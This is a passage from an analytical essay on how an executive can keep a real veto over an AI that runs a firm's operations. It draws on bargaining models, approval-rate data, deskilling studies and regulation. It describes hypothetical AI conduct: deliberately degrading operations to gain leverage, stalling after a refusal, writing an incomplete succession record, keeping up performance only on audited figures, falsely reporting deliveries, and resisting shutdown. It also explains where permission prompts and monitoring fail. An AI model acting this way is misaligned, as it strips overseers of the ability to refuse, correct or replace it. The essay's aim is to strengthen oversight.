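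Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call "contingent delegation". The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse a project afterwards, but only at a large loss. She does so only when leaving the project in place would lose her more, so she lets some projects stand that she would not have chosen. They compare this to impeaching a president, or to a takeover that removes a company's managers. Their principal reverses one project, whereas an executive who replaces an AI has to move a whole business, but both weigh the loss from making the change against the loss from leaving things as they are.

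No one seems to have estimated the replacement cost in any firm that an AI runs, though it was plainly small for Andon Labs' shops and cafés. An estimate would also have to include the risk that the next operator, perhaps a copy of the same model, aims at 80 too. An AI with an ideal of 80 does better when the ceiling is higher, so the firm cannot safely leave it in charge of the manuals, passwords and supplier contacts that a successor would need.

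### When a refusal puts the setter's role at risk

In the replacement formula, the executive decides separately whether to dismiss the AI. Rejecting a proposal might also lead to the AI losing the power to write plans, and the AI would then have to consider this risk each time it made a proposal.

Callander and Martin examined this in 2025 by modifying the model of decaying policies in which a permanent setter gradually gets its ideal policy. In their version, if the other side refuses a proposal, the decay stays in place, voters blame the setter for it, and the power to propose may pass to the side that refused. They focused on the extreme case in which that power always passes to the refusing side.

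When the executive can write the next plan herself, the AI often has to propose something closer to her ideal. Suppose, in a simplified example with two quarters, that the firm stands at 60, her ideal is 40, and the ageing plan will cause a running loss of 5 this quarter unless someone updates it. If she refuses the AI's proposal, she loses 25 points this quarter, but she writes the next plan and sets it at 40. If she signs, the AI's plan stays in force for both quarters, so she signs only if it is at most 12.5 points from her ideal. The AI could have got 65 if refusing didn't let her write the next plan. It now proposes 52.5, because refusal would mean 60 for one quarter and 40 for the next, an average of 50.

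If the running loss were 30 instead of 5, she would lose 50 points by refusing, and the AI could get 65. Callander and Martin find the same pattern in their much richer model, where the setter has "negative leverage" when decay is small and positive leverage when it is large. Policy never settles in their model, because it moves away from the setter's ideal in many small steps and back towards it in occasional large jumps.

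In the main numerical example, when policy is already at the setter's ideal, it moves in the other side's favour more than 94 percent of the time. Setters who make concessions keep their position for a long time, with a median of more than 20 periods for those who take over when policy is at their own ideal. Long-run outcomes still favour whoever writes the proposals, which is why the setter is willing to concede something to keep that role.

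The two sides fail to agree when policy is close to what the refusing side wants and decay is small, because the setter can then offer little worth more than the power to propose. Callander and Martin give the US border security bill of 2024 as an example of a refusal for the sake of power. The bill contained large concessions to Republicans, but Senate Republicans blocked it after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help Joe Biden in the coming election.

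This would describe a firm only if someone blamed the AI for bad service after a refusal and could take the planning away from it. Voters tend to blame the government in office, but a board might blame the executive who said no, especially if the AI had explained in its own reports what went wrong. Refusing would then endanger her position instead of the AI's. In the model, the setter concedes less when the transfer of power is uncertain.

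Whoever takes over the planning must also be able to write a workable plan and have it carried out. If the AI lost the right to draft plans but kept running operations, it could still move the firm towards 80 without a proposal. The AI must value its future influence too, since a system that aims only at this quarter's sales would have no reason to accept 52.5 now in order to write the next plan.

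An AI running operations could cause decay on purpose, which is the largest difference from the model. In the two-quarter example, raising the running loss from 5 to 30 would turn a 7.5-point concession into a 5-point gain.

### How often programmers refuse an AI's plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some of the best evidence of how people use a veto over an AI. It can ask the user to approve a plan it has written or a single step, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to take single steps.

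The figure for plans is far above the rate at which directors disagreed with their chief executives, which shows that people do not just approve whatever an AI puts in front of them. But these users are in a very good position to refuse. They are not bound by a take-it-or-leave-it rule, because they can tell Claude what to change and get another plan. They can also do the work themselves, and refusing leaves their code unchanged, so in the model's terms a refusal does not worsen their fallback.

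The model predicts a high rejection rate for people in that position, but finding one does not test the model, because nobody has compared these users with others whose projects would deteriorate if they rejected a plan. Users may also reject a plan as a first draft they want to adjust, in which case 39 percent overstates how often people and the AI really disagree.

The gap between 39 and 3 percent is hard to attribute to the fallback, since refusing a command also usually leaves the code as it was. Most commands are probably harmless, so there is less to refuse. Anthropic also suspects that many users approve permission requests out of habit. In an experiment that supports this, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous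 commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But neither fact easily explains the fall from 17 to 5 percent within a session, which suggests that each extra request made people less attentive.

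Users also gave up some of their veto power. About half of command-line users had set rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The executive did much the same when she let her AI place small orders without asking. Requiring her approval for every order would not necessarily protect her. If she refused 3 percent of requests, as these users did, she would stop one or two of the fifty orders that took the firm from 40 to 60.

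For a firm whose AI runs operations, the figure for plans is probably the more misleading of the two. A programmer who rejects a plan can leave the project alone for a week and find it unchanged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that users can review edits to a project through version control, which records each change. An executive who rejects a plan can't restore the firm to an earlier state. Orders and bills keep arriving, and the AI whose plan she rejected handles them.

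## Keeping a fallback that the AI does not control

Version control protects programmers because someone set it up before the AI proposed anything. Before the AI submits a plan, an executive can likewise decide what the firm will do if she rejects it. Oregon similarly replaced its schools' very low fallback budgets with the previous year's spending.

A state can set a fallback budget by law, but a firm that sets a fallback rule also needs someone to carry it out, and the AI may be its only operator.

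### Four rules for what follows a refusal

Suppose again that the executive wants the firm to reinvest 40 percent of its free cash and the AI aims for 80. The table applies the setter formula to four rules the firm could adopt. The loss sizes are assumptions.

| What follows a refusal | Points she loses by refusing | Highest plan she accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations stop | 50 | 90 | 80 |
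| The AI carries on, after drifting to 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| The AI carries on at 40, but badly | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Other people restore 40 and run it | 5 | 45 | 45 |

If the AI keeps running operations after she rejects its proposal, she loses 20 points whether operations have drifted or are just running badly, so the firm ends up at 60 in both cases. If other people can run her own policy almost as well as the AI could, the AI can get no more than 45.

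These results assume that she has nobody ready to take over from the AI unless the rule provides for it. If she had someone ready, she could replace the AI under any of the rules, and the replacement cost would limit what she accepts. Preparing to restore 40 has the same effect as lowering that cost to 5 before the AI writes its next plan.

"Reject means shut down" leaves the executive in the weakest position, for the same reason that zero-base budgeting can, even though it may look like the strictest rule. A standstill would be 10 points worse for her than the AI's favourite plan, 80, so she signs that plan. Even if a shutdown would hurt the AI too, this gives it no reason to ask for less, because it can foresee that she will sign and the shutdown will never happen.

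The AI may also control how long a standstill lasts. Suppose she loses 5 points for each day without operations. If she could approve a new plan within two days, she would lose 10 points by refusing, and the AI could get no more than 50. But if operations restart only when she approves a plan, and only the AI can write one, the AI could take ten days to write the next draft, and she would then accept 80.

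Shutdown works well as a fallback for a business that can close without serious harm, such as Andon Labs' café. The same rule becomes more dangerous as a firm grows and customers come to depend on it, even if the rule's wording doesn't change.

An executive should still be able to stop the AI in an emergency, for example if it starts paying money into the wrong account. She can keep that power without having the AI shut down automatically whenever she rejects an ordinary plan.

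### Why restoring 40 takes upkeep

A fallback that would lose her only 5 points today gets worse with age, and the people who knew how to run it move to other jobs. If neglect adds 5 points to that loss each quarter, restoring 40 would lose her 20 points after three quarters, and the rule would then be no better than letting the AI carry on at 60. After seven quarters the loss would be 40 points, and the AI could get her to accept 80.

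Using the "last approved policy" as the fallback creates another problem, because each approval can move the fallback. Suppose the executive considers only the current quarter and signs a plan for 45. Refusing the next plan would then restore 45 instead of 40. She would lose 5 points for the distance from her ideal and 5 because other people run the firm less smoothly, so she would accept 50. The firm could reach 80 after eight approvals, just as it did when plans went out of date. A far-sighted executive would give way more slowly, because refusing keeps the better fallback for next time.

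She can avoid this by choosing the baseline separately from the AI's plans. If every refusal leads back to 40, whatever she has signed since, the AI can never get more than 45. She might review the baseline once a year, at a time when no plan from the AI is awaiting her decision.

Upkeep has to be paid for every quarter, including quarters in which she refuses nothing. Measured in points, the trade-off might look like this:

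| Upkeep each quarter | Loss if other people run the firm at 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 |

The AI proposes a plan whose distance from 40 equals the loss in the second column, so she bears that loss as well as the upkeep. With these invented figures, she does best to spend 5 points on upkeep and accept an imperfect fallback. If the AI's ideal were 45, she would end up only 5 points from her own ideal without any upkeep, so a reserve would not be worth keeping for her veto alone. She might still want one in case the AI's supplier went out of business.

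### Records and contracts

To restore 40, people need the list of suppliers, the prices, the usual order quantities, the delivery routes and the passwords, as well as the number itself. Writing this down takes staff time, and so does keeping it current.

Many firms would start with an incomplete record of how they work. Experts told Bussewitz (2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*) that companies often fail to properly document procedures such as bookkeeping and data processing. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, added that employees do a lot of work that isn't in their job descriptions, such as keeping a team together. A firm could therefore follow its written baseline exactly and still run worse than before.

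The AI could write the baseline with little effort, since it already has the information. But it could leave out what a successor would need, or record the current 60 as normal. A safer arrangement would let the AI read the record but not change it, and require a person to approve each update.

The firm must also be able to undo what the AI has done since. It can restore a price list from a backup in minutes, but it can't undo a warehouse lease that way, so it needs to secure a way out when the AI signs the contract. Suppose a warehouse rents for $10,000 a month on a two-year lease, or $12,000 month by month. The monthly contract costs $48,000 more over two years. If the executive gives up the warehouse after six months, the monthly contract saves her $168,000, assuming she can't sublet. She should choose it if she thinks the chance of leaving then is more than about 22 percent.

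A cap on the length of contracts that the AI can sign alone would be simpler to enforce than a calculation for each one, but many short commitments can still add up to a large one, as the fifty small orders did. A rollback can also be incomplete if the person who takes over corrects new decisions but leaves the old ones in place, as several models did in the share-trading experiments.

### Whether people keep the skill

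Someone has to run the restored policy, and people who have worked alongside an AI for years may no longer be good at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI tool marks possible polyps on the screen as a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

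A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using an AI tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the tool. It counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
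|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Given the margin of error, a modest loss of skill is possible, but probably not a lasting one as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted slightly different things. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two did about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, so their individual results mean little.

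Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. If so, a reserve team would perform more like the Polish doctors on the day after an executive refuses the AI's proposal, and more like the Norwegian doctors some months later. She would lose more in the first weeks than later, and an executive under pressure this quarter would feel that early loss most.

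Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up after they started using it, though doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the work of six doctors, too few to settle much, and found that those who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained conventionally.

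A colonoscopy tool only marks areas on the screen, and the doctor still does the examination. A purchasing manager whose AI has placed every order for two years has had no practice in that time, so I expect a larger loss of skill than either colonoscopy study found.

A firm could prevent this by having people run part of it all the time, perhaps one region or one product line. They would stay in practice, and the firm would lose only whatever advantage the AI has in that part. The arrangement fails if the part is too easy to run, or if staff quietly ask the AI for help.

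A second AI from another developer could be cheaper to keep ready than a human team, and it would not lose skill through lack of practice. But it might share the first AI's blind spots or favour expansion for the same reasons. A human team may fall further behind as AI improves, even if the team gets no worse. If the AI could run the firm 15 points better than the team could, handing operations to the team would lose the executive 15 points, even if everyone on it did excellent work.

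### Firms that brought people back

Some firms have already returned work from AI to people, though none of these cases followed a rejected plan. In the best-documented case, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some former employees and others from suppliers, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The engineers train younger staff, review designs every week and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well. A Ford vice president said the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers.

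Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a J.D. Power survey of initial quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Ford gives its people much of the credit, but it reversed course only in part and also uses an AI vision system to check connections in 33 plants. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers and how much from better AI.

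Ford also had somewhere to find experienced engineers. An executive who starts looking for such people only after rejecting a plan may wait much longer than a quarter, and she would have to put up with the AI's operations in the meantime.

The Swedish payments company Klarna began hiring human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are, partly because companies do not always announce them. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* cites some studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI either reversed the decision or only regretted it.

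The testing company SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 16 percent said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. This is hard to believe as an estimate for the whole workforce, because it would mean tens of millions of people, while Bussewitz describes AI-related job cuts as affecting tens of thousands.

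About half of those workers (51 percent) wanted a substantial pay rise to return, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8 percent would not go back under any circumstances. If these answers are typical, a firm could rehire most of its former staff, but at a higher cost. An executive who needs them by Monday might have to pay even more, since they would have the same kind of leverage over her that the AI has.

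### Outside figures and trial runs

The executive also needs to know when to use her fallback. She can use bank statements, stock counts and calls to customers to check how the firm is running without relying on the AI's dashboard. An accountant or a small outside firm could collect this information, and they would not need to check everything. If the AI reports that every delivery arrived on time when one in ten was late, someone who phones 20 customers at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one late delivery.

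Such checks fail if nobody reads the results, if the AI supplies the list of customers to phone, or if it learns which figures people check and keeps up performance only on those. People could also compare the AI's results with those of a part of the firm that they run themselves, because bad weather would delay deliveries in both.

With numbers like these, the executive would not have to hand over operations every time she rejected a proposal. She could let the AI carry on at 40 as long as outside data showed that it was following the policy and running the firm properly, and bring in the other operator if it stopped doing either. Even if the AI performed badly, she would lose little more than 5 points if she noticed quickly.

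The fallback could look fine on paper and still fail, so the firm has to test it. Suppose other people run the firm for one week of each thirteen-week quarter. If they run it at a loss of 5 points, the executive loses about 0.4 points over the quarter. If the loss turns out to be 30, she loses about 2.3 points but learns that she would have accepted a plan worth only 70 to her, and she can repair the fallback before the AI proposes such a plan.

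A trial run also means she doesn't have to rely on the AI's forecast of what would happen after a refusal. But the trial will make refusal look easier than it is if managers pick a quiet week, or if the AI fills the warehouse and clears the invoices beforehand. A real refusal might come at the busiest time of year, with the invoices unpaid. Unannounced trials would be more realistic but also more disruptive. An outage at the AI's supplier would be the least convenient trial, which makes it worth studying afterwards.

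### What laws and guidelines secure

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and similar financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. The provision, which myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8* reproduces, covers failed suppliers, disrupted business, terminated contracts and "a deterioration of the quality" of the service, which counts as a running loss in the model.

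Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a firm must be able to leave a technology provider without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) lists these three outcomes and provides for a separate exit plan for each contract, with a log of every test. Applied to an AI that runs operations, the law would require that the firm be able to replace the AI with almost no loss.

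DORA also sets out grounds for ending a contract, which, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, include evidence that a supplier manages its technology risks poorly. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from the vendor Copla that most institutions think a termination clause and a notice period are enough. Copla has a commercial interest in saying so, but the model supports its point, because a clause that lets the executive dismiss the AI does not strengthen her veto if nobody else can do the work.

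An exit plan that meets DORA's standard would therefore give an executive a usable fallback. But DORA covers only the financial sector, and it requires exit strategies only for services from suppliers. A bank that built its own AI would still have to follow DORA's general rules on managing and testing technology, but it would not have to plan an exit. Exit plans also protect continuity of service rather than the executive's policy, so a bank could move smoothly from one AI to another and still be reinvesting 60.

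Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, override or reverse their output, and stop them "in a safe state". The Act treats systems that recruit staff as high-risk, so these duties would probably cover an AI like the one that hired baristas in Stockholm. A plan to reinvest 60 percent of a firm's cash would not by itself make a system high-risk.

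These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will mainly secure the right to say no. If an executive stops the AI running a warehouse, locking the doors and cancelling the orders would put the warehouse in a safe state, but the executive would still have no one to run it.

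RAND's advice comes closer to what the executive needs. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity", or check whether they could restore human decision-making. This requires keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. In the running example, the obvious benchmark would be the points lost in a week without the AI. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum numbers of people in the groups that make high-stakes decisions. More people would strengthen the executive's veto only if some of them could run the firm without the AI, since a larger group facing a shutdown would have the same reason to sign. Firms don't have to follow either recommendation.

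On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for the models it develops in-house. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and any AI systems they delegate work to must also follow shutdown instructions. Models must also stay within the bounds that operators set and must not deceive people to evade oversight. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

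If training made models reliably follow such a code, it would address several ways an AI can weaken a veto. A model that kept within its bounds would drift less, and one that did not deceive would give honest forecasts of the consequences of a refusal. The shutdown rule matters for the handover, because other people cannot run the firm at 40 while the AI keeps placing orders for 60. But the rule only ensures that the AI can be switched off. If the executive has no records, staff or second operator ready, switching it off would leave her with a standstill and a loss of 50 points, so she would sign the plan for 80.
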